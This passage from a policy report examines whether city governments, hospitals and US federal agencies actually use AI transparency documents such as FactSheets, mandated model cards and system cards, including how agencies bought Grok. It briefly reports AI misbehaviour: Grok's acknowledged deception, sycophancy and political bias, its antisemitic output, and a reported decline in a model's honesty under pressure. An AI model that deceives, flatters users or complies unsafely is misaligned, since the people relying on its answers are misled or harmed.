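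The forms from two chatbot suppliers show why the answers about performance are so weak. One claimed "high accuracy" based on internal tests and customer feedback. The other reported that its system currently had 79.5% precision, against a target of 90%. The figure is more useful to a buyer, even without an explanation of how it was measured, but it makes the product look worse. A supplier that expects its form to appear in a public registry next to a competitor's claim of "high accuracy" has a good reason to leave the figure out.

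None of the suppliers that reported results had tested on a publicly available dataset. A chatbot that gets 80% on one set of questions may still be better than one that gets 90% on a different set written by its maker.

### One form with three purposes

For the other half of the study, Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total. They found that the interviewees wanted three different things from the FactSheet.

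Many suppliers wanted the FactSheet to show what their product is good for. The coalition makes completed FactSheets public and searchable, so one may be the first thing a potential customer sees, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Some buyers were happy with this focus. A finance specialist at a small city didn't care how the AI worked, only how it would solve the problem.

People on both sides also wanted the form to help agencies judge quality, as the coalition had intended when it launched the form. Suppliers mostly supported stricter evaluation in principle, because it could set a good product apart and prevent its sale to customers it didn't suit.

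The third purpose was to start a working relationship. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled telling a supplier to do the best it could with the form. The supplier felt safe enough to give imperfect answers, and the two sides continued from there.

These purposes call for different answers to the same question. Suppose a company sells a tool that checks building plans and often misreads handwriting. The FactSheet includes a question about when the model performs poorly. If the company treats the form as an advertisement, it will write that results vary with image quality. A city that wants to judge the tool needs the error rate on handwritten plans and how the company measured it. To start a relationship, the company only has to admit that handwriting is a problem and offer to test the tool on some of the city's own files. The advertisement is of little use to the city, but a company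 that publishes its error rate may lose the sale to a competitor that published an advertisement.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and rely on audits, pilots and their own tests to judge quality. One supplier answered the question about poor conditions by saying that outcomes "totally depend on the use case", which they read as an invitation to discuss what the city has in mind. That reading seems generous, since the answer could equally be an evasion, and the study doesn't track whether suppliers later provided the missing numbers. Still, the form could help a city employee who doesn't know what to ask, because a vague answer at least shows where to ask for more detail.

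Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, writes more bluntly in a summary for TechBetter's *New research* that suppliers "are not providing useful information for decision making". The paper does not call the FactSheet a failure. All four researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders on the study, which might have softened their criticism. But they also advised the coalition not to base a quality certification solely on the forms, which its leaders probably did not want to hear.

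### Why suppliers hold back

Suppliers gave related legal and commercial reasons. American public-records laws let anyone request documents that a government holds, so suppliers assume that whatever they write to a city could reach a competitor. An early version of the GovAI Coalition's form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, also carried a warning that their answers might become public. Suppliers were most protective of their methods, which one executive called "our edge", such as how they write prompts or fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task).

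This explains missing prompts better than missing accuracy scores. A company could reasonably keep its prompts secret, but an accuracy score doesn't reveal how to build the product. When a supplier withheld its score, it was probably because the score was unimpressive or nobody had measured it.

Many suppliers also couldn't answer because they had built their products on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and didn't know what data that company had used. Several interviewees suggested adding standard entries for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". A developer's system card would be a natural source for these entries, but it might not help much with training data, which Anthropic's September card covers only briefly.

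Kuehnert and colleagues report that agencies often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates when the answers lack detail, but don't say how many agencies do this. These documents can't supply the missing information on bias or accuracy, but they do help when details are confidential, because an auditor inspects those details on the buyer's behalf. Nobody offers a comparable certificate for how a model behaves, and several of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted one.

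Governments could instead make disclosure compulsory. San Francisco requires city departments and their suppliers to answer 22 standard questions about AI systems, and it publishes the first results in its *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. The inventory covers systems already in use, so it can more easily inform a renewal or another city's choice than the original purchase decision. Federal agencies must now request model cards or similar documents before they buy certain AI systems.

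### How far the use goes

Together, the two studies say something about all five levels of use.

| Level | Evidence from local governments |
|---|---|
| Requested | Well documented among coalition members, but optional and easy to bypass |
| Opened | Coalition reviewers check forms for completeness, and agency staff describe reading them |
| Understood | Doubtful, especially for performance figures |
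| Compared across suppliers | Very difficult, since suppliers test on their own data |
| Decisive | A few cases in which disclosure, or a refusal to disclose, changed the outcome |

City employees can struggle to interpret suppliers' figures as well as their vocabulary. A privacy manager in a large city, whom the researchers call Jennifer, described asking suppliers for their R-squared value, which measures how closely a model's predictions match the data. Her department didn't know what to do with the reply, because nobody could say what value was good enough. The right threshold depends on the use, since an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts pothole complaints could be disastrous in one that identifies suspects. Under existing guidance, each city sets its own thresholds, and an employee who has never bought an AI system has little basis for choosing them.

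In the clearest case of decisive use, a supplier refused to give basic information about its model's performance, telling Rebecca (also a pseudonym) that it was "proprietary". Rebecca worked in a city that required an AI review for purchases. City policy listed this answer as unacceptable, so she turned the purchase down. The policy stopped a supplier that refused to answer, but one that had written "high accuracy based on internal testing" might well have passed.

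Another city's supplier was open about the limitations of its autonomous drones, so the city wrote its usage policy to keep them out of settings where they were less accurate. This is the best example in either study of disclosure working as its advocates hope. However, Johnson and colleagues don't say whether the information came from a FactSheet or a conversation, and Kuehnert and colleagues don't describe a purchase that a completed FactSheet changed.

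Rebecca also had the authority to reject a purchase. In other cities, the people who ran the AI review could only advise. Many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards, and better documents wouldn't have stopped them.

### From FactSheets to system cards

We probably can't infer much about frontier developers from the lack of information in FactSheets. The nine people interviewed from suppliers all worked for companies with at most 200 employees, one of which had only one person. Companies that small may have no one whose job is to test for bias. Anthropic's system cards, by contrast, contain plenty of numbers.

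Enterprise buyers face the same trouble interpreting test results, and theirs may be worse. If a city's privacy manager can't tell whether an R-squared value is good, an insurer's purchasing officer is unlikely to do better with a frontier developer's tests for deception. Comparing products should be somewhat easier for enterprise buyers, because frontier developers often report results on the same outside benchmarks. But developers also run many evaluations of their own, and buyers can't compare those any better than a city can compare two chatbot suppliers' internal tests.

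Publicity probably affects system cards and FactSheets differently, although it tempts developers to advertise in both. Frontier developers write system cards partly for researchers and regulators, who would notice if bad news were missing, whereas a small company's FactSheet may have no expert readers. In its September card, for example, Anthropic reports a decline in its model's honesty under pressure. Corporate questionnaires may also draw out more than the FactSheet does, because private companies can ask for details under a confidentiality agreement, which public-records laws largely prevent cities from doing.

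The agencies in the FactSheet study had joined a coalition devoted to responsible AI, and the researchers recruited mainly from people who were active in it. These buyers were interested and had a two-page form with questions they had chosen themselves, but the researchers found no purchase in their interviews that the form had decided. An ordinary company would presumably make less use of a much longer document written for someone else. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the FactSheets were often so empty that even a keen reader had nothing to act on. A fuller document might have changed more decisions, at least in cities like Rebecca's, where the reviewer could stop a purchase.

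## Hospitals and mandatory AI model cards

Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required companies that make certified health-record software to supply a model card with each predictive tool in their products, so hospitals have received cards for much of their AI without having to ask. The government has decided to end the requirement on December 28, 2026. When it proposed this, it said it had no public evidence that anyone had opened a card.

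The rule reached nearly all acute-care hospitals outside the federal system. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but these hospitals use certified software and rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Hospitals mostly avoided the trouble cities often had in getting suppliers to disclose anything, so their experience should show whether buyers read the cards once they have them.

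### What the cards contain

The requirement comes from a rule called HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that runs the certification programme, finalised it in late 2023. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) defines a predictive tool broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and supports a decision with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A typical example is an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

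For each tool, developers have to disclose 31 facts that ONC calls "source attributes". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists the nine categories they fall into. The entries below are invented examples for a sepsis alert.

| Category | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Details of the tool | The record-system company built it and paid for it. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. |
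| Purpose | To warn nurses that an adult on a general ward may develop sepsis within six hours |
| Uses to avoid | Children and maternity patients |
| Development inputs | 400,000 stays at five large city hospitals; vital signs, laboratory results and age |
| Fairness process | The developer compared error rates by sex, race and age before release. |
| External validation | A university team tested it on 60,000 stays at two other hospitals. |
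| Performance | It catches 70% of sepsis cases, and one alert in six is correct. |
| Ongoing maintenance | The developer rechecks its accuracy every year. |
| Update schedule | A new version every two years |

A small rural hospital could learn from this card that the developer trained the tool on patients at large city hospitals, who may differ from its own patients, and that nurses would have to respond to five false alarms for every real case. The hospital might then decide to try the alert on one ward first, or to leave it off.

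This model card suits a buyer much better than a frontier developer's system card does. It describes a finished tool in its intended setting, uses the same headings for every developer, and has 31 entries, whereas Anthropic's September system card has 212 pages. If corporate reviewers ignore system cards mainly because they suit buyers poorly, hospitals should be more interested in these model cards.

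Readers of a model card still have to work out what its entries imply. In a letter opposing the change, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a tool that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The tool used health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. In 2019, researchers showed that it underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they had less access to care and so tended to cost less. If a model card had listed cost as the tool's prediction target, it would have contained the essential clue, but a reader would still have had to realize that cost understated Black patients' needs.

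The cards also don't cover every tool a hospital uses. A record-system developer must supply a card for any predictive tool in its certified product, even if another company built the tool, according to ONC's *decision support interventions* guidance. But when a hospital builds its own tool or connects one from elsewhere, the developer only has to provide fields that users can fill in (ONC, 2024). A hospital that compares the record company's sepsis alert with a rival's may therefore have a full card for one and empty fields for the other.

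### Why ONC dropped the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, to scale back the certification programme. Healthcare Dive (2025) reported that the rule would remove 34 of the 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would eliminate the model cards.

ONC gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2025). Software developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards while treating patients. ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one source attribute. It also had none that the cards had improved care, for example by prompting hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test deployed ones on local data.

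When ONC introduced the cards, it forecast that they would help hospitals choose more accurate tools, and that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later understood that these benefits were "not being realized", and concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to organisations deciding whether to use a tool.

ONC also argued that developers found the requirement burdensome, that technology companies outside the certification programme didn't have to comply with it, and that President Trump had ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI. For these reasons, the administration might well have dropped the cards even if hospitals had been reading them, so its decision is weak evidence about their value to buyers.

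ONC's final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 originally proposed, but the cards were still among the cuts. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the companies that make record systems, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. ONC had cited the association's April 2025 letter for the claim that clinicians lack time. When the letter was written, the cards had existed for less than four months, and the association's members were the companies that had to write them.

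According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's final reasoning was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that responsibility for safe algorithms belongs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. If the summary is accurate, ONC first had no evidence that anyone read the cards and later said that few people did. The later claim is stronger, although it is probably true of clinicians.

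### Committees as the intended readers

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members include many of the people who run hospitals' data systems, reports that health systems "request and review" model cards from current and prospective suppliers when they consider adopting AI. AMIA's *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the cards as material for the groups that decide which AI a health system should use. AMIA didn't argue that doctors consult them at the bedside.

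This is the most direct statement that hospitals use the cards, and AMIA's members are in a good position to know. But AMIA gives no count and names no hospital, and it wanted to keep the rule. It also concedes that physicians "may not always access" the information, but argues that they would trust a tool less if the information weren't available. That is plausible, since physicians may care that others can check a tool even if they don't want to check it themselves, but it still requires someone to do the checking.

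Evidence from California shows more clearly that hospitals need model cards than that they read them. In 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they deal with racial bias in the decision tools they buy. Many said they relied on the supplier's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally had little insight into how it worked. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The California Department of Justice sees these answers as a reason to keep the cards. The answers do show a gap that a good card could help fill, but they also show that hospitals had been buying and using the tools without that information, much as companies do.

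The state's other evidence comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies that has its own model card. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered a CHAI survey in March 2025 rated transparency about AI as important. Agreeing with that takes no effort, and the respondents included technology companies and academics as well as hospitals. CHAI also introduced its cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. This is stronger evidence because those organisations had to do something, but it doesn't show whether a card changed what any of them bought.

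Hospitals have a legal reason to consult model cards. A federal rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and the cards contain this information. A compliance officer could look it up without considering whether the tool is accurate. This would count as using the card, but it might not affect the choice of supplier.

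### What hospitals test themselves

The best figures on hospitals' own checks come from an annual American Hospital Association survey funded by ONC. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had monitored or evaluated some after introducing them.

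The shares are lower for hospitals that checked most or all of their models:

| Check | At least some models | Most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

Few hospitals said they didn't check their models for accuracy or bias. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had evaluated them for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias. The person answering was typically the chief information officer, so at some hospitals the results of any evaluation evidently hadn't reached the person in charge of the technology. About half of hospitals responded to the survey, and they reported on their own practices. The researchers adjusted for differences such as size and location, but hospitals that are proud of their AI programmes may have been more willing to answer.

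Hospitals answered these questions between April and September 2024, before the cards became compulsory, so the figures can't show that cards led to more testing or that testing made the cards unnecessary. But 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, whose members could have used a card. Very few of the companies and cities in the previous sections seem to have anything similar.

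Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* gives a less flattering picture of how hospitals test AI, based on interviews with 25 health-system executives by KLAS Research and a centre at UPMC, a large hospital group in Pittsburgh. Of the 25 organisations, 23 (92%) said they evaluate outside AI tools before deployment. But only 11 had a data platform or other environment for doing so, so at least 12 of the 23 were testing without one, or didn't know they had one. Some ran formal test cases with the supplier, while others held a small pilot. Several found it hard to validate AI built into a supplier's platform.

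Large hospitals can do much of this work themselves, but small ones may have too few patients. Suppose a rural hospital has 40 sepsis cases in a year and its new alert catches 28 of them, or 70%. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The outside test on 60,000 stays in the invented card would give a more precise estimate, though for different patients. Small hospitals also evaluate their models less often than large ones, so they have the most to gain from a good card, but they probably have the fewest staff who can interpret it.

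### Whether anyone opened the cards

No published study appears to count how often hospital staff open the cards. Such a count should be possible, since the cards are inside software that can record what its users do. ONC cited developers' usage figures for 2024 to justify removing a different feature from the certification programme. For example, customers of Epic, which makes one of the most widely used record systems, used that feature to reconcile 66 million medications that year. ONC had no comparable figure for the cards, so it relied on the absence of public evidence.

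The suggestion that no doctor, nurse or administrator in the country had looked at a source attribute is hard to believe if taken literally. Two-thirds of hospitals with predictive AI have a committee to evaluate it, and some of their members must have been curious. The association for record-system companies could have settled the question by asking its members for a count. A very low count would have helped its case, so the lack of a count slightly suggests that the companies hadn't checked.

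Counting how often cards are opened in the record system could also understate their influence. If one analyst copies a card into a memo for a committee of twelve, the software records one reader, even though the memo could affect whether the hospital uses the tool on thousands of patients. A nurse who clicks on a card by accident would count as much as the analyst.

### Whether the cards did any good

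The lack of evidence of benefit that ONC cites deserves even less weight, because there was hardly time for any to appear. The cards became compulsory in January 2025, and ONC published its proposal that December. In that time, a hospital would have had to read a card, change a decision and see the results, and someone would have had to study and publish them. The $3 billion forecast, by comparison, covered ten years. AMIA asked ONC what literature review or evaluation it had carried out, and argued that there was too little evidence to judge the cards either way.

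The way hospitals get predictive AI also limits what a card can change. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used tools from the company that makes their record system. Hardly any hospital would replace that system because its sepsis alert performed poorly. By the time staff see the card, the hospital has in effect already chosen the supplier. Staff can still decide whether to switch the tool on, for which patients, and what risk score should trigger an alert to a nurse. These decisions can matter a great deal to patients, but they don't move much money between suppliers, and a hospital would normally record them only in its own minutes.

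Better patient outcomes are a demanding standard for a document. Someone has to read and understand the card, the hospital has to act on it, the resulting change of tool or setting has to produce better predictions, and clinicians have to respond to them. The cards could fail to improve outcomes because of a problem at any step, including problems unrelated to disclosure. Some benefits would also be almost impossible to observe, such as the false alarms avoided when a hospital keeps the sepsis alert off its maternity ward because of a card.

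A fairer measure would be whether hospitals that read the cards made different decisions. ONC could have added a question about the cards to the annual hospital survey, which it funds. Comparing survey results from before and after January 2025 wouldn't be enough, because the share of hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models for bias had already risen from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, before any hospital was entitled to a card. A further rise in 2025 might only continue that trend.

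AMIA and California both argued for keeping the cards, but neither named a hospital that had rejected, restricted or retested a tool because of one. Both had good reason to look for an example, and AMIA could have asked its more than 6,000 members. One year may have been too short to produce a published study, but it was long enough for a hospital to report an example. Most likely, clinicians seldom open the cards, some hospital committees read them, and the cards have rarely changed a major decision so far. ONC had reason to doubt its original forecast, but not to conclude that hospitals have no use for the information.

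### When hospitals have to ask again

From December 28, a hospital that wants this information will have to request it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. Record-system developers have already built the software to display the cards, so some may keep supplying them voluntarily. AMIA fears that developers could instead charge extra for features that were once required, and that small hospitals might not be able to afford them.

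Hospitals' contracts in 2027 could be better evidence of demand than the two years of compulsory cards, when few hospitals needed to ask for the information. If large health systems with AI committees don't insist on it, it will be hard to argue that they relied on it. The same omission by a small rural hospital would be more ambiguous, because the hospital may want the card but have no leverage over the company that runs its records system.

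## US federal agencies and required model or system cards

In December 2025, the White House told federal agencies to start requesting model cards for language models. Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave the instruction in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum usually known as M-26-04. OMB issues purchasing rules to the rest of the government. In the same month, the US health department proposed to stop requiring model cards for hospital software. Most of the standard corporate questionnaires do not request model cards.

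### What agencies must request

An agency that invites offers for a language model has to ask each supplier for four things:

1. An acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate uses of the model from inappropriate ones.
2. A model, system or data card. OMB expects these to summarise the training process, the known risks and what the developer did about them, and benchmark scores. It notes that few suppliers produce all three kinds of card.
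3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the government's principles for AI. A general inbox is enough.

An agency can request more than this basic tier if its plans for the model call for it, for example because the public will use the model. The enhanced tier covers the system prompt, the content filters, the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests, any training done outside the United States, and any changes the supplier made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A supplier that resells another company's model may also have to disclose how it modified that model.

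Agencies must also request information about language models inside other software, but OMB accepts that resellers may have little to provide because they depend on the developer's cooperation.

Agencies should also state in the contract which of these requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if they find a violation and the supplier refuses to correct it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that a supplier that fails a material requirement could also face a competitor's legal challenge, exclusion from federal contracts, or liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government. The threat to payment is weak for the best-known models. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency,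 had already negotiated access to several of them for $1 or less per agency, and 43 agencies had signed up by the time of the memorandum, according to Federal News Network.

The largest exemption is for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military operations, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the requirements to them where practicable. OMB also exempts free open-source models and AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration. Agencies should add the requirements to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending a contract.

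Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it, so the requirement may last about as long as the one for hospitals did.

### Why the government wants the cards

M-26-04 carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. Agencies are supposed to use the cards to check a model against these principles, and any requests in the enhanced tier should be directly relevant to the principles.

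The memorandum doesn't call for a frontier safety framework or mention biological weapons or loss of control. An official using Anthropic's September system card for this purpose would look for the passages on political bias, honesty and factual errors, and could skip most of the other 200 pages. OMB doesn't ask anyone to read the 31 pages on catastrophic risks, and they wouldn't help Anthropic win the contract. The agency would still receive them with the rest of the card, so a cybersecurity specialist there might read some of them.

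The cards may not be much use even for checking bias. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB set no minimum content for them. A supplier can therefore comply with either two pages of generalities or 212 pages of test results. Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for stricter rules on government AI, also objects that suppliers evaluate themselves. OMB's earlier purchasing guidance called for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat this for language models.

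### From requesting a card to using it

Agencies must obtain enough information to determine whether a model complies with the two principles, which seems hard to do without reading that information. But OMB doesn't define a passing result or require a written analysis of the card. Crowell & Moring notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit the purchase of any particular model. An official could put the card in the contract file and record that the supplier had provided it, without assessing its contents.

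Federal agencies have to judge competing offers by the factors they announced in the solicitation, the document that invites the offers. A card can therefore help a supplier win only if the solicitation includes relevant factors. Footnote 12 of the memorandum lets an agency use suppliers' disclosures more broadly when it evaluates offers under that condition, but it doesn't require agencies to include such factors.

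Suppose an agency scores offers out of 100, with 50 points for performance, 30 for price and 20 for security. One supplier sends a detailed system card and another sends a thin one. Both meet the request, and neither earns any points for its card. If the agency instead reserved 10 of the points for how well suppliers document their models' weaknesses, the supplier with the detailed card could win a close contest because of it. Both suppliers would also have a reason to write a better card next time.

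Staff would need help to award those 10 points fairly. Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer of the health department, told Federal News Network that the memorandum gives purchasing staff cover to ask harder questions. He added that somebody would have to write them new templates and a "vendor due diligence playbook". City employees had the same difficulty with the GovAI FactSheet.

### How two agencies put it into practice

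The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting staff, requires much more than the memorandum from which it takes its title. Before the department issues a solicitation, the office that wants the AI must assess its likely impact, including on privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity. A high-impact system needs approval from the chief AI officer, lawyers and cybersecurity staff. The solicitation should set minimum accuracy thresholds, require a plan for testing and reducing bias, and request model documentation.

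It should also contain evaluation criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability". Footnote 12 calls for this kind of factor, so a card could earn a supplier points at the Energy Department. However, under the letter, the staff who run each purchase decide how much weight to give these criteria and what evidence to accept, so a supplier might score just as well with a few paragraphs of assurances in its proposal.

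The letter comes with a contract clause that specifies content in more detail than OMB did. The supplier must document the system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and known risks, which is most of what a good model or system card contains, although the clause uses neither term. On request, the supplier must also describe the red-teaming it did before release. That description could cover some of the material on severe risks, though the department's stated concern is still accuracy and neutrality.

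The department excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. It said further guidance would follow, because the policy is hard to apply to research. Some of the department's most technically capable AI users therefore don't have to comply with the letter's requirements yet.

GSA's version matters more because its contracts serve agencies across the government. After two rounds of comments, it issued a clause on AI that became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. They still have to provide documentation and testing methods related to the principles if the government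 asks, Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*.

| | OMB memorandum | Energy Department clause | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Agency must request a model, system or data card | Supplier must document capabilities, limitations and known risks | Supplier provides documentation and testing methods on request |
| Tests | Agency may request the supplier's bias tests | Supplier tests for bias and rechecks compliance every year | Government may run its own automated tests |
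| Changes to the model | Agency should consider requiring updated disclosures | Supplier gives advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety | Supplier reports changes that materially weaken safeguards or performance, or increase bias, within seven days |
| If something is wrong | Agency may terminate if the supplier won't correct it | Agency may withhold payment, suspend functions or terminate | Government may suspend use at any time |

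The rules on reporting changes could prove more useful than the cards. An agency learns about a new model from a new system card only if someone there notices the card and compares it with the last one. Under the GSA clause, the supplier has to tell the agency if its safeguards become weaker. But the supplier decides which changes are material enough to report, and it has an obvious interest in reporting few of them.

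### How agencies bought Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good test of whether suppliers with weak safety documents lose federal business. Hickok reports that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. In a later model card, xAI acknowledged deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias, but gave no meaningful detail on what it was doing about them. The card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias", an omission that an official who had to check the model for ideological neutrality could have found with a word search.

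The government also had its own information about the models. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources, describes the National Security Agency's classified review of several language models in November 2024. The agency found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude, and these concerns deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok. Its reasons included training data whose sources were hard to trace, weak safeguards, and too little red-teaming by xAI.

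A good system card covers those three subjects, so the refusal shows a large buyer turning down a developer over the kind of facts that safety documents contain. The Journal's sources don't say where the office got these facts, and it could have learned them by testing Grok or questioning xAI.

Under the Trump administration, GSA's leaders met xAI in June 2025 and pursued a partnership. It fell apart after Grok produced antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler, according to Newswav's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract*, which draws on Wired's reporting. In July, the Pentagon gave xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. In September, GSA reached an agreement with xAI that lets any agency buy Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. It was the cheapest and longest of GSA's AI deals at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s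 Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

GSA seems to have relied on its own tests in the meantime. An official told Datamation that the agency was running safety benchmarks and had tried to find the root cause of Grok's problems. According to *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, GSA's safety team reviewed Grok 3 and Grok 4 and found Grok 4 suitable.

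More than 30 advocacy groups disagreed and asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use. They had sent OMB three letters by February 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. They argued that Grok's racist, conspiratorial and false output violated OMB's rules, which tell agencies to stop using unsafe AI. Hickok's group joined the campaign. The groups mostly cited Grok's public behavior, which was much easier to explain to officials and journalists than a gap in a model card.

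By then, a team at GSA had reached a similar view. In a report that circulated among the agency's leaders, the team found that Grok's failures weren't limited to unusual cases and reflected a tendency toward "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Largely because of such concerns, GSA kept Grok off USAi, its platform where federal employees can try different models. But Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing service, told the Journal that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok available for other agencies to buy.

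GSA's approval of a product for its price list soon came to serve as reassurance about the product itself, much as a well-known brand can. In February 2026, a government nutrition website sent visitors to the public version of Grok, and the administration told GovExec (2026) that Grok was "an approved government tool".

Warnings had even less effect at the Pentagon. The team under Matthew Johnson, its chief of responsible AI, had circulated memos on Grok's safety problems. Johnson left in February 2026, partly over a concern that safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. The same month, news outlets reported that the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok on classified systems. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that it was unclear what documentation xAI had provided about Grok's safeguards, or whether the department had evaluated it.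 M-26-04 didn't oblige the Pentagon to request a card for this purchase, because it exempts national security systems, including some of the deployments where a hidden weakness could do the most damage.

Civilian agencies have made little use of Grok. In *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026), Reuters examined the government's AI inventory for 2025, which lists more than 400 AI uses with a named supplier. Three involved Grok, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Anthropic's. One of the three was a pilot at Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory of the kind the Energy Department's letter leaves out.

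Agencies' limited use of Grok has simpler explanations than xAI's safety record. In 2025, agencies could buy Grok under the GSA deal only during the last three months, whereas many already used Microsoft software that came with an OpenAI model. A Pentagon source told Reuters that Grok was "just not the best model out there". xAI also lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs in April because the chatbot didn't meet the department's requirements, though Reuters' source didn't specify which ones. Companies barely use Grok either. The security firm Netskope counted 2 Grok users in every 1,000 among its corporate customers, down from a peak of 5, but this figure doesn't show whether companies were worried about safety or preferred better products.

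Meanwhile, the military has expanded its use of Grok. xAI was one of seven companies to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks in May 2026. In June, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). Stanley was defending an xAI data centre in a pollution lawsuit, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needs it. On August 31, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for more than 3 million military and civilian personnel.

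Grok and ChatGPT have both cleared Impact Level 5, a standard for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Like a SOC 2 report, this standard covers data protection, not the accuracy of the model's answers. xAI has also begun seeking FedRAMP High, a demanding federal security approval for cloud services. As in corporate vendor reviews, vendors need security approvals to make a sale, but a thin model card has apparently not been an obstacle.

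The officials who resisted Grok had better evidence than a model card, since some had tested the model or read the results of a classified review. They kept it off one platform and delayed its use in parts of the Pentagon, but they couldn't stop the main purchases, and a more candid card probably wouldn't have changed that. Grok is an extreme case, though, because Musk had led the administration's cost-cutting effort and that effort's staff had promoted Grok inside the government. An ordinary supplier with the same documents might have done worse. When the 42-cent agreement ends in March 2027, M-26-04 will still be in force, and agencies that place new orders for Grok will have to request a card.

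### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the Pentagon was bringing in xAI, it was removing Anthropic, which had received a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, a condition that xAI accepted. Around the beginning of March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems.

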